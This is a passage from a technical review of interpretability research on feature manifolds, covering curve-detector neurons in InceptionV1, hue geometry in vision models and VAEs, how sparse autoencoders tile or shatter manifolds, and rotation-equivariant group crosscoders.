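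The radial plot for mixed3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. These gaps exist partly because other neurons, which the group called double curve detectors, respond to two orientations each and help to fill them. Some of Gorton's SAE latents also help to fill the gaps.

### A recipe for other properties

The curve experiments extend to any property that an experimenter can render and vary gradually. To go from the tuning of individual neurons to the shape of a manifold:

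1. **Choose a property and a scale.** Decide beforehand whether the values form a circle or a line, and what counts as an equal step.
2. **Render a dense sweep.** Steps of 5 degrees give 72 orientations. Finer steps are worth trying over a short range, since the wisps in the heat map show that activations can jump.
3. **Record at a matched position.** In mixed3b, neighbouring grid positions are 8 pixels apart in a 224-pixel image. Place the middle of each arc at the recorded position and rotate the arc about that point. Rotating a 60-pixel arc about the centre of its circle would move it by up to 120 pixels, or 15 grid positions, and the loop would then partly reflect location.
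4. **Average out nuisance properties.** Draw every orientation in several colours, radii and textures, and average the activation vectors for each orientation. With six colours and five radii, the 72 orientations require 2,160 images.
5. **Project the averages.** Subtract their overall mean and apply principal component analysis. For a property with several harmonics, plot later components as well as the first two.
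6. **Colour each point by its value.** A gradual change of colour along the curve suggests that the order has survived.
7. **Check the neighbours in the full space.** The nearest points to 40 degrees should be 35 and 45 degrees. A flat plot can make distant values appear to touch, or hide a place where they really do.

Averaging works best if the contributions of different properties add, as in the model of Bhalla and colleagues. They don't always add in practice, because tighter curves widen the neurons' tuning, so an average over radius blends loops of somewhat different shapes. It is safer to plot the loop for each radius before combining them.

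*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) applied the same approach to fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. The stimuli varied in orientation, and also in the ratio between the two frequencies to check robustness. Each neuron preferred a limited range of orientations, and together they covered the full circle. Properties that are not circular give open curves. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a small model trained to predict the next frame of a simulated car in a valley. Images with the car at different positions produced activation vectors that lay along a single curve, in order of position.

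### Hue in networks trained to recognize colours

Colour has three coordinates, usually hue, saturation and lightness, so an experiment that varies hue has to control the other two. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026), for example, uses plain patches at a fixed luminance and four levels of colour intensity.

Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of the experiment in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*. They used Munsell chips, standard colour samples spaced in steps that look roughly equal to people. Their networks had to identify which of 1,600 chips matched the surface of an object floating in a computer-generated room, under many kinds of natural light. Training penalized every wrong answer equally, so the task did not specify that orange is close to red.

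They then tested 330 chips under five lights and averaged the activations for each chip. They used multidimensional scaling instead of principal components, arranging the chips as points so that the distances between them matched the measured differences. In DeepCC, a simple network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, the chips formed an almost perfect hue circle in the first fully connected layer. Distance from the centre corresponded to saturation, and a third dimension to lightness. After rotation and alignment, these three coordinates explained 91% of the variation in the chips' Munsell coordinates, compared with 63% in the first convolutional layer.

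The raw input to the network already matched the Munsell coordinates at 66%, so the resemblance in the first layer did not require learning. Copies of the network with random weights also matched the coordinates fairly well in that layer, but their match declined with depth while the trained network's rose. This is good evidence that training produced the circle in the later layer.

A network evidently doesn't need a human-like hue circle to recognize colours well, however. Flachot and colleagues trained four other networks on the same task, and the best match in any of their layers was 53%. All four still identified the chips more accurately than DeepCC, with median scores of 85% to 100% against its 75%.

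### Hue in image generators and vision-language models

Many text-to-image models generate a compressed version of an image, which the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) then converts into pixels. The VAE's encoder does the reverse. In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) passed 400 solid-colour images through the encoder of one such model, FLUX.1, and averaged the vectors across each image. Three principal components accounted for 100% of the variance. The first corresponded to lightness. In the plane of the other two, hues formed a circle and saturation corresponded to distance from its centre, so the whole shape resembled two cones joined at their bases. They found a similar organization in the VAEs of three other image generators.

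The result is less surprising given that a solid-colour image is fully described by three numbers, for red, green and blue. If the encoder copied them through a linear map, its output would also have three components. The cube of possible red, green and blue values already has hue arranged around the diagonal from black to white, with more saturated colours farther from it. The sweep shows that the encoder preserves this arrangement for flat colours, but showing that it adds anything would require a comparison with the raw pixels.

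Pach and colleagues also tested the geometry beyond the solid patches. They predicted the colours of images that FLUX was still generating, using only black, white and six hues as reference points. For plain walls, after 20 of 50 steps, the error in average colour was 7 on a standard scale of perceived difference. Running the VAE's decoder on the same unfinished images gave an error of 18.

Other models have less regular circles. *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a circular correlation of −0.69 between an image's hue and its angle in the plane of the second and third components. A perfect match would have a magnitude of 1, and the minus sign only means that the two angles run in opposite directions. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) found a closed loop in vision-language models, which take both images and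 text. The greens lie close together on this loop, which the paper attributes to the influence of words for colours. The hue scale may also contribute, since equal steps in the usual hue angle do not look equally different to people, and a wide range of angles looks green.

Goodfire states that image models represent colours on smooth surfaces structured by hue, saturation and lightness, citing Flachot and colleagues, Pach and colleagues, and Yeh and colleagues (2025). The four networks that outperformed DeepCC are exceptions, so this is not a general rule for image models.

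### Why a smooth loop is weak evidence

Convolutions, ReLUs and pooling are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in their input causes only a small change in their output. A network built from them therefore maps any continuous sweep of images to a continuous curve. If the sweep returns to its first image, as a rotating arc does, the curve closes. The curve would also close in a network with random weights or in the space of raw pixels.

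The loop is informative only in the properties that continuity does not guarantee. For example, a red arc and a green arc trace separate loops in pixel space as they rotate. In a layer that represents orientation independently of colour, the two loops should nearly coincide once their means are subtracted, with the point for 40 degrees on one close to the point for 40 degrees on the other. An experimenter can measure how closely the loops match, repeat the measurement on the pixels and on an untrained copy of the network, and attribute only the difference to training. The same comparison works for the number of dimensions and the spacing of the points. Without it, a tidy plot may be due more to the drawings than to the network.

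### Drawings, photographs and the choice of property

Clean arcs on a plain background are rare in photographs, and they caused activations 24 standard deviations above average, which suggests that they are unusual inputs. A network might handle them differently from the curved edge of a cup in a photograph. The rotated photographs are a good check for the neurons in mixed3b, because they produced the same handover between neurons as the drawings.

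Studies of colour show what can go wrong without such a check. Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, point out that uniform images reveal where an encoder places colours but not how it encodes colour together with the content of a real scene. They used a million small patches from photographs to approximate the encoders of five VAEs by linear maps. All five had one axis for brightness and two for opposing colours, so the broad arrangement was not an artefact of using uniform images. But when they added a constant to one channel and decoded the result, small changes affected only colour, while larger ones also altered edges and textures. The channels that carry colour also carry spatial detail, which uniform images could not have revealed.

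Intermediate stimuli are another option. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) shows each of 330 Munsell chips both as a flat patch and as a shaded sphere. The sphere adds shape and contrast while the surface colour stays controlled. The paper also uses nearly 8,000 images whose foreground objects are labelled with colour words.

Even a well-designed sweep samples very little of what a neuron might respond to. *Understanding neurons using response geometry* compares a sweep to slicing an onion, where the pattern depends on the direction of the cut. Two neurons can have the same preferred image, but as noise is added to it, one may keep responding just as strongly while the other responds less and less. They could have identical tuning curves for clean drawings and still respond differently to photographs. A sweep over curves also cannot reveal that a neuron responds to, say, cat faces, so the group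 sorted photographs as well.

The main limitation of drawn stimuli is that the experimenter has to know the property in advance. Orientation and hue are obvious candidates, but a contrast between fine and coarse texture is not. The group had not expected high-low frequency detectors to exist, and could draw suitable stimuli only after finding them while inspecting the early layers neuron by neuron. The inspection worked because each of those neurons responds to a recognizable pattern. Where a layer spreads a property over many polysemantic neurons, inspecting them one at a time may not reveal what to draw.

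## Sparse autoencoders and the splitting of manifolds

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lets a researcher look for properties without naming them first, but the researcher then has to work out what makes each latent fire. This is harder for feature manifolds, because an SAE tends to split a manifold among many latents, and the list of latents doesn't show which ones belong together.

### SAEs on the early layers of InceptionV1

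Gorton trained SAEs on the first five layers of InceptionV1, using activation vectors from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Training continued for about 500 passes over the data, or 5 billion vectors in total. Most positions in a photograph show background and produce small activations, so she sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations. In the two mixed layers, she saved more computing time by using only one branch of filters:

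| Layer | Part used | Input channels | Latents | Sparsity penalty λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | whole layer | 64 | 128 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| conv2d1 | whole layer | 64 | 256 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| conv2d2 | whole layer | 192 | 768 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| mixed3a | 3×3 branch | 128 | 1,024 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| mixed3b | 5×5 branch | 96 | 768 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

To interpret a latent, she used feature visualization and photographs from ten equal intervals of activation, because the strongest examples alone can be misleading. Some latents were easier to interpret than the neurons that contributed most to them. For example, one neuron in mixed3b responds to object boundaries, but more strongly to those with fur on one side. The SAE split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation.

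Gorton studied curves by drawing arcs of many orientations and radii and comparing how latents and neurons responded. Some latents closely matched the ten known curve neurons, and others responded most strongly at orientations in the gaps between them. Gorton shows only some of these new latents, gives no total, and describes the paper as a very early report that offers examples. The paper therefore establishes that such latents exist, but not how completely they cover the circle of orientations.

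A latent in a gap may not carry any information that the neurons lack. In the idealized family of ten neurons, a curve halfway between two preferred orientations activates both neighbours at 81%. A latent whose direction is the sum of those two neurons' axes would respond most strongly to that curve. The neurons' joint activity already specifies the orientation, and the SAE adds a direction for it.

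### The double curve neuron

Neuron 359 of mixed3b responds to curves at two very different orientations. Gorton suspected superposition and looked at the three latents that contributed most to the neuron. Two of them each responded to curves at one of the orientations, while the third still responded to both.

To test whether this third latent was a failure of the SAE, she trained two more SAEs with larger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double curve latent fell and those of the two single curve latents rose. This trend suggests that the double latent is partly a product of the training settings. The trend is weaker evidence about the network itself, because a larger penalty favours whichever description needs less total activation, whether or not later layers treat the two curves separately.

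### Features spread across branches

Gorton had trained SAEs on single branches because she expected each feature to stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. In an appendix added after publication, she tested this by training SAEs on all of mixed3b and measuring how much of each latent's positive weight fell on the 5×5 branch. The share ranged from almost nothing to about 80%, and no latent lay entirely within the branch.

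Curve detectors were among the most concentrated latents, so the original results for curves still hold. For many other features, an SAE trained on one branch receives only part of the representation and can miss the feature altogether. Preliminary results for the later layer mixed4e looked similar. In mixed5b, a small fraction of latents were concentrated in the 5×5 branch, and most were spread more widely across branches.

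Gorton's evidence that the curve latents form a manifold first appeared only in a social-media post. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024), a paper on a related kind of dictionary, cites only that post for the claim. The paper also plots the latents of an ordinary SAE trained on all of mixed3b, using UMAP, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a page so that neighbours tend to stay together. The curve latents show some internal structure in this plot, but UMAP can distort distances and break or join shapes, so the plot can't establish that the latents form a loop.

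### Tiling a circle

A simpler experiment shows why an SAE would use many latents for one manifold. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle of radius 1 in a plane. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, are enough to reconstruct every point, but SAEs with 8 or 24 latents reached a slightly lower loss by tiling the circle, which means arranging their directions around it so that each latent is active on a shorter arc. Adding latents kept lowering the loss until there were dozens.

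The gain comes from the sparsity penalty, as a short calculation shows. Suppose that *n* latents are evenly spaced around the circle and that the two nearest to a point reconstruct it exactly. The sum of their activations, averaged over the circle, is

tan(π/n) / (π/n).

This is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24, and it can't fall below 1. Going from 4 latents to 24 reduces the penalty but doesn't improve the best possible reconstruction. A real encoder only approximates these activations, but the same principle applies. Tiles can therefore appear even if nothing in the network divides the circle into parts.

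Fel and colleagues make a similar argument about SAEs that limit the number of active latents. Faithfully reconstructing a curved manifold takes about one latent per linear dimension, whereas a tile approximates a short stretch with a single latent, so a tighter limit favors tiles. They describe Gorton's curve latents as the predictable result of applying the wrong kind of sparsity to a manifold, and report that a dictionary of subspaces represents the whole loop in one unit.

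### How many latents go to each feature

Tiling matters mainly because an SAE has a fixed number of latents, and those that tile a common manifold are not available for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues analysed this trade-off with a model adapted from Ari Brill's work on the scaling of neural networks.

The model assumes that each latent serves one feature, that its direction lies in that feature's subspace and that the subspaces are perpendicular. Superposition violates the last assumption, as they acknowledge. Let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs on which feature *i* is present, nᵢ the number of latents assigned to it and Lᵢ(nᵢ) the remaining loss when it is present. Training then has to choose the nᵢ that minimize

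Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σᵢ nᵢ = N.

If every feature is either present at full strength or absent, one latent is enough to represent each. The best allocation of N latents gives one to each of the N most common features, so each additional latent represents a new feature.

Manifolds change this because a second or hundredth latent can still reduce the loss. Michaud and colleagues assume that features become rarer according to a power law, pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α), and that tiling brings diminishing returns, L(n) ∝ n^−β. A large α means that frequency falls steeply from one feature to the next, and a small β means that the loss on a manifold falls slowly, so more latents remain useful for longer. At the optimum, one more latent must bring the same gain wherever it goes. This gives

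nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

- **α < β:** γ is below 1, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N.
- **β < α:** γ is above 1, and the most common manifolds keep a fixed share of the latents however large the SAE becomes. The number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent in the second case is 0.7, so an SAE ten times as large finds only about five times as many features.

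A single manifold can be enough to cause the problem. In a simulation with α = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common feature a manifold and gave each of the others a single direction. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found about 3 million features. Since each of the other features needs only one latent, roughly 97 million latents tiled the manifold.

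This bears on the features that SAEs fail to find, which Anthropic's notes of July 2024 call the dark matter of neural networks. An SAE with 13 million features had found some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, although the language model also had information about individual coffee shops there. Olah estimated that the model has at least a hundred times as many features and attributed the shortfall to the rarity of the missing ones. If β is below α, tiling would increase the shortfall, and enlarging the SAE would help less than expected.

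### Evidence on the two exponents

Nobody has measured α or β reliably for a real network. To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of SAEs for Google's language model Gemma 2 by how often they fire. The frequencies fell as a power of rank with exponents between −0.57 and −0.74, and they infer that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula, frequency falls with rank i as i^−(1+α), so those exponents would make α negative and therefore less than any positive β. They warn that tiling and other effects could distort the frequencies. A more speculative estimate, from the rate at which language models improve with size, puts α between 0.07 and 0.34.

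They estimated β with synthetic spheres. Hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05, and for the higher-dimensional ones the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. All the positive estimates of α are larger than this β, so manifolds of this shape would cause the problem.

When the points also varied in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead levelled off at about 2*d* latents for a feature that spans *d* dimensions, probably because the SAE used one latent for each direction along each axis. SAEs with a different activation function, JumpReLU, behaved the same way. Michaud and colleagues call this probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling. One would expect such variation in distance if a feature's intensity scales its vector, as in the cones that Engels and colleagues found.

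Thresholds may explain the difference. A latent needs a threshold of about 0.97 to fire only within 15 degrees of its direction on a circle of radius 1. At radius 0.5 the same latent never fires, and at radius 2 it fires up to 61 degrees away. So a threshold that gives narrow tiles at one intensity gives tiles of the wrong width at another. If thresholds are the reason, the result may not extend to SAEs that keep the *k* largest activations, because multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of its latents when they have no biases.

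Michaud and colleagues say they are unsure how ripples would affect tiling, which leaves another gap in the argument. The curve manifold of InceptionV1 spans at least six dimensions, so 2*d* would be 12 or more. A dozen latents with narrow tuning curves could simply be providing the directions needed to reconstruct the loop.

The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit this explanation. Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that can cover several layers, with 10 million latents. Only ten of these formed the main family for counts from 1 to 150, which lie on a curve mostly within six dimensions. For most counts, two of the ten were active, and the ten together reconstructed the curve well, with mild kinks near each latent's direction. This looks like tiling, since each latent covers a limited range, but using ten latents for six dimensions doesn't suggest that the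 crosscoder wasted any.

### Nearest neighbours in trained SAEs

If many latents tile a manifold, neighbouring latents should point in almost the same direction. With 24 latents evenly spaced around a flat circle, neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Michaud and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in trained SAEs.

For Gemma 2, few latents had extremely similar neighbours. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. Michaud and colleagues examined one of these SAEs more closely and found that the nearest neighbour of each such latent was dead, meaning that it did not fire once in more than 250 million tokens of text, so these pairs could not have been dividing a manifold between them. Many of the live latents responded to single digits or letters, which the researchers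 could not explain.

In InceptionV1, by contrast, Michaud and colleagues trained an SAE with 7,680 latents on mixed3b and found that what they call a meaningful fraction of the latents had very similar neighbours. This could be a sign of tiling, but it could also mean that the SAE contains duplicates. Two copies of a latent that share an activation add no more to the penalty than a single latent would, so the penalty does little to discourage duplicates. Testing the latents on drawn curves could help distinguish these explanations, since duplicates would respond most strongly at the same orientation and tiles at slightly different ones. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether tiling prevents real SAEs from finding rare features.

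### Capture, shattering and dilution

Whether an SAE wastes latents is a different question from whether its latents represent a manifold in a usable way. Bhalla and colleagues define what success would look like. An SAE captures a manifold M with embedding dimension *k* if some fixed group S of at most *k* latents reconstructs all of it:

‖x − Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, with the sum over i in S, for every x on M.

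The same few latents then act as coordinates, and their activations change gradually along the manifold. The alternative is tiling, which they divide into two regimes:

| Regime | Latents used for the manifold | Active at any one point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | about *k* | the whole group |
| Shattering | many more than *k* | one or a few, with little overlap between regions |
| Dilution | many more than *k*, often ten times as many | a small group that overlaps heavily with those nearby |

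All three can reconstruct the manifold accurately, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show which one an SAE has reached.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an SAE that reconstructs a manifold well also captures it if *k* latents span the manifold's subspace and no two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more. For *k* = 6 the limit is 1/11, so every pair of directions must be within about 5 degrees of perpendicular. Large dictionaries in superposition are unlikely to meet this condition. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with an idealized search that permits negative activations. Without negative activations or help from a bias, a loop around zero needs at least *k* + 1 latents, so a strict limit of *k* is hard for ordinary SAEs to meet.

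### Synthetic manifolds and a language model

To compare the regimes, Bhalla and colleagues built 48 manifolds, six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments. They placed the manifolds in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space and made each input by adding one point from each of four manifolds. They trained SAEs with 512 latents on 2 million inputs, varying the number of active latents per input from 3 to 25.

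Their main test keeps only the latents whose directions explain most of a manifold's variance and measures how much of the manifold they reconstruct. If the score is close to 1 with only as many latents as the embedding dimension, the SAE has captured the manifold. They also counted the latents that fired on at least 10% of a manifold's points and measured how widely each latent's active points were spread.

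With few active latents per input, the sparse autoencoders shattered the manifolds. With an intermediate number, a compact group of latents spanned each manifold. When many were active, redundant latents fired at every point. Bhalla and colleagues report that capture was best at around four active latents. This is surprisingly low, because the eight shapes have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, so reconstructing four shapes at once should take at least ten latents. The best setting in this test may therefore be a compromise between the manifolds rather than one that fully captures each.

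They next trained five types of SAE on a middle layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens. They looked at properties such as temperature, colour, age and date, whose manifolds they had found by varying one word or number in a sentence. Reconstruction improved as they included more latents and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the embedding dimension, a pattern they classify as dilution. Among the latents that responded to years, some fired on every tenth year, in response to the last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

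The directions of individual latents also matched poorly from one SAE to another, although the patterns of activation along a given manifold matched well. This could explain why retraining an SAE often produces different latents, since the same curve can be divided in many ways. The original curve latents of InceptionV1 may likewise be one of many equally good ways to divide their manifold.

### Regrouping latents by direction

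If an SAE has split a manifold, one can try to find the pieces and put them back together. Engels and colleagues did this by clustering latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, then reconstructing the language model's activations using only the latents in one cluster. In these reconstructions they found circles for weekdays, months and years.

The method works well on finely tiled manifolds, where each latent is similar to the next and a clustering algorithm can follow the chain, but less well when there are fewer latents. Each pair of the four latents that reconstruct a circle is either perpendicular or opposite, so none of the similarities is positive even though all four belong together. Bhalla and colleagues make the same objection for captured manifolds in general, and for tiles that are adjacent but do not overlap. Ringing can make similarities negative even between latents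 on the same side of a loop.

Separate features that often occur together can also have similar directions, as the months do in the experiment by Prieto and colleagues, so a cluster is only a candidate manifold and needs further tests.

### Regrouping latents by activity

Bhalla and colleagues instead group latents by when they fire. Simple co-firing counts have two weaknesses: a latent that fires on almost everything co-fires with every other latent, and two unrelated latents may fire together because both depend on a third. They address these with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if latent *i* is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability

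p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent *i* fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly *i* and *j* are related once the activity of all the other latents is known. It is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they exclude each other.

The procedure has five steps:

1. **Record the activity.** Run the SAE on many inputs and note only whether each latent fires.
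2. **Fit the couplings.** Computing the probabilities exactly would require a sum over every possible pattern. The method therefore predicts each latent from all the others, using log odds of 2(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ), and a penalty removes weak couplings.
3. **Find communities.** Ignore the signs of the couplings and use a standard algorithm for networks to find groups with strong connections. Exclusion counts as much as co-firing because tiles on different parts of a manifold rarely fire together.
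4. **Check the dimension.** Apply principal component analysis to the activations of each group's latents. A sharp drop after the first few components suggests a low-dimensional shape.
5. **Plot the shape.** Project the original activation vectors onto the subspace that the group's directions span. In Bhalla and colleagues' comparison, this preserved the geometry better than plotting the latents' activations or the partial reconstructions.

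The signs of the couplings help identify the regime. Couplings are mostly positive in a captured manifold, mostly negative in a shattered one and mixed in a diluted one.

On the synthetic data, the couplings separated the manifolds most clearly when about 8 to 16 latents were active per input. With fewer active latents, the same latents represented several manifolds and the groups became less distinct, while with more, single manifolds split into several groups. In Llama 3.1 8B, the procedure recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, and it also found a new one related to measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

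Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, the three most relevant to each of colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising model's couplings and conditional co-firing, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, separated the three groups best. Cosine similarity and the correlation between activations failed to separate them. This test gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to the much simpler co-firing measure. It was also small compared with the unsupervised search, where the SAE had 32,768 latents, which form about 537 million pairs.

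Exclusion is harder to detect for rare latents. Two unrelated latents that each fire on 0.1% of inputs would fire together on about one input in a million, so never seeing them together in a million inputs is only weak evidence that they exclude each other. Couplings also can't fully distinguish a manifold from properties that occur together, because conditioning on the other latents removes an indirect connection only if one of those latents represents its cause.

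The procedure has the most difficulty with dilution, the regime that Bhalla and colleagues found in real SAEs. Mixed couplings don't form clear communities, and a latent that responds to several properties can connect unrelated groups. Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping a workaround, and Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* says that processing the latents after training is probably not the most efficient approach. The published tests cover synthetic data and a language model. The curve latents of InceptionV1 would be another useful test, because their responses to drawn arcs show independently which latents belong on the loop and in what order.

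## Dictionaries built on rotation and reflection

If a dictionary recorded which latents are versions of the same feature, nobody would need to regroup them after training. For some properties, a researcher can supply this information by transforming the images. In October 2024, Gorton did this for rotations and reflections with a method she called the group crosscoder. It relies on equivariance, a regularity that researchers had already found in vision networks with simpler tests.

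### Equivariance, built in and learned

A representation f is equivariant to a transformation g if, for every image x,

f(gx) = M f(x),

where the map M depends on g but not on x. If M changes nothing, the representation is invariant to g. Convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts by design, because moving the image moves the grid of activations with it. Nothing in their design does the same for rotation, but the curve neurons of InceptionV1 behave as if something did. In the idealized family of ten, turning the image by 36 degrees about a position passes each neuron's activation on to the next, so M just reorders ten numbers.

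This behaviour may come from a symmetry of the whole task. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) consider a network whose output respects a symmetry such as mirroring. Mirroring the first layer's weights and adjusting the last layer's to match gives new weights that compute the same function. Suppose the network is also identifiable, meaning that any two sets of weights for the same function differ only by a simple rearrangement of each layer, such as a reordering of its neurons. The rearrangement that relates the old and new weights is then the map M for each layer, so every layer is equivariant, apart from inactive neurons.

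Identifiability is an open problem for deep ReLU networks. In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl found that equivariance of the whole network does not always imply equivariant layers, though they conjectured that it does in trained convolutional networks. Shahverdi and colleagues also trained small classifiers with a penalty for treating mirrored images differently. With tanh activations, most first-layer filters were either symmetric or had a mirrored partner, sometimes with its sign reversed. A fitted linear map predicted the first layer's response to left-right mirroring with a median error of 8%, compared with 48% for up-down mirroring, which the penalty did not cover. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the errors were 19% and 56%.

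A network can also learn a symmetry from transformed copies of its training data. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) shows that this approach, combined with regularization, can make a whole network equivariant.

Neither result accounts for rotated curve detectors, because classifiers of photographs are not usually invariant to rotation of the whole image. A more likely cause is that an edge or curve can occur at any angle within the small patch an early neuron covers, and most angles are useful for recognizing something. The same argument would not apply to dog heads, which are rarely upside down in photographs.

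### Linear maps between original and transformed images

In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) tested entire layers of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. They transformed an image, ran it through the first few layers, applied a linear map to compensate for the transformation, and used the remaining layers to classify the result. The map moved the grid positions, then mixed the channels within a small neighbourhood, using the same weights at every position.

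The unmodified network misclassified 43% of ordinary images and 75% of those that were flipped vertically or rotated by 90 degrees. With a separate map for each layer and transformation, the results were:

| Layer where the map acts | Error, vertical flip | Error, 90° rotation | Channels invariant to horizontal flip | Channels invariant to 90° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 43% | 44% | 54% | 44% |
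| Conv2 | 46% | 46% | 51% | 11% |
| Conv3 | 46% | 47% | 62% | 31% |
| Conv4 | 48% | 49% | 89% | 26% |
| Conv5 | 51% | 53% | over 99% | 22% |

In the first layer, the maps compensated almost completely for the image transformations. They compensated less fully in later layers, which Lenc and Vedaldi attribute to more specialized features. Horizontal flips needed no map, since the network already classified flipped images almost as well as the originals.

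From the third layer on, maps fitted to reduce classification errors did much better than maps fitted to reproduce the activations, even though the latter matched the activations more closely. A low error in the table therefore means that a map preserves what the classifier needs, but the map may not reproduce the full representation. A map for a whole layer also doesn't show which features change places.

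### Families of rotated, reflected and recoloured neurons

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found that many individual neurons in InceptionV1 are transformed copies of one another. Rotated copies are common in the early layers. A family of curve detectors repeats after 360 degrees of rotation, line detectors after 180 and detectors of hatched textures after 90.

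Other families vary in hue. Some neurons, found up to the seventh or eighth layer, respond to one hue in the centre and the opposite hue around it. Colour contrast neurons, which respond to opposite hues on two sides of a boundary, vary in both hue and orientation. Shifting the hues by 180 degrees swaps the two sides, as does rotating the pattern by 180 degrees. A feature manifold for colour contrast would therefore have two circular coordinates, hue and orientation, and each point on it would correspond to two pairs of values.

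In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and horizontally flipped pairs more common, for example among detectors of dog snouts and S-shaped curves. Scaled copies, such as small and large circle detectors, usually occur in different layers. Olah and colleagues also include looser families, such as dog heads with short and long snouts, which don't fit the mathematical definition of equivariance well. Some families are missing copies.

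The researchers had found these families by eye, so they looked for an independent check. They trained a new network in which half the neurons had 16 rotated copies by design and the other half were invariant to rotation. Its accuracy was very poor, but it learned counterparts of several families from mixed3b, including detectors of curves, object boundaries and oriented fur. This suggests that the families don't just reflect which neurons the researchers chose to look at, although they also compared the two networks' features by eye.

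### Training a group crosscoder

Individual neurons may miss features in superposition, so Gorton looked for transformed copies among the units of a dictionary. Whereas an ordinary crosscoder covers several layers or models, hers reconstructs one layer's activations for several versions of the same image. For mixed3b, the procedure was:

1. Make 32 versions of each ImageNet photograph: 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees, and the mirror image at 16 angles. These operations form what mathematicians call a dihedral group.
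2. Run the untransformed image through the network and choose ten grid positions, with a preference for long activation vectors. A circular mask excludes the corners, where rotation causes edge effects.
3. For every other version, apply the inverse transformation to the grid of activations and read the same ten positions. Each position then corresponds to the same part of the scene in all 32 versions.
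4. Join the 32 vectors from a position into one long vector x. With 480 channels, x has 15,360 entries. Its first block, x₀, comes from the untransformed image.
5. Train the dictionary to predict all of x from x₀ alone.

The formulas are close to those of an ordinary SAE:

- encoder: f(x₀) = ReLU(Wx₀ + c)
- decoder: x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x₀) dᵢ
- loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x₀) ‖dᵢ‖

Gorton set λ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ and made a single pass through the data. Because the encoder receives only one version, each latent must predict how the layer would respond to the other 31. Its direction dᵢ has 32 blocks, one for each version. If a latent responds to curves at orientation θ, its first block approximates the contribution of such a curve, the next block approximates the contribution of a curve rotated by 22.5 degrees, and so on. The 16 rotation blocks are therefore roughly 16 points on the curve manifold, in order.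 They are somewhat smoothed because the latent also responds to orientations near θ.

Rotating a feature then only requires rearranging its blocks. A rotation by 22.5 degrees shifts the blocks by one place within each half of the vector, while a reflection swaps the halves and reverses the order in one direction around the circle. Gorton compares two latents by trying all 32 rearrangements and keeping the best match:

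Sᵢⱼ = max over g of cos(dᵢ, g·dⱼ).

Latents for curves at 0 and 90 degrees have different directions, for example, but their blocks line up after four shifts.

### Clusters and repeating blocks

Gorton used UMAP to reduce these similarities to four dimensions and then to two. The latents formed clusters that largely matched the families researchers had previously proposed for mixed3b. One cluster contained detectors of corners and divots (sharp curves that stick out) and ranged from angular to rounded shapes. The boundaries between families were less clear in the plot of an ordinary SAE's latents.

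This comparison changes both the dictionary and the similarity measure. Gorton compared the crosscoder's latents by best-match similarity, but the SAE's latents by ordinary cosine similarity, which separates rotated copies. The clearer clusters could be due to either change or both. An earlier method that Gorton describes in an appendix could help to show which. It records an ordinary SAE latent's activations on all transformed versions of many images and rearranges them in the same way, but she published no results from it.

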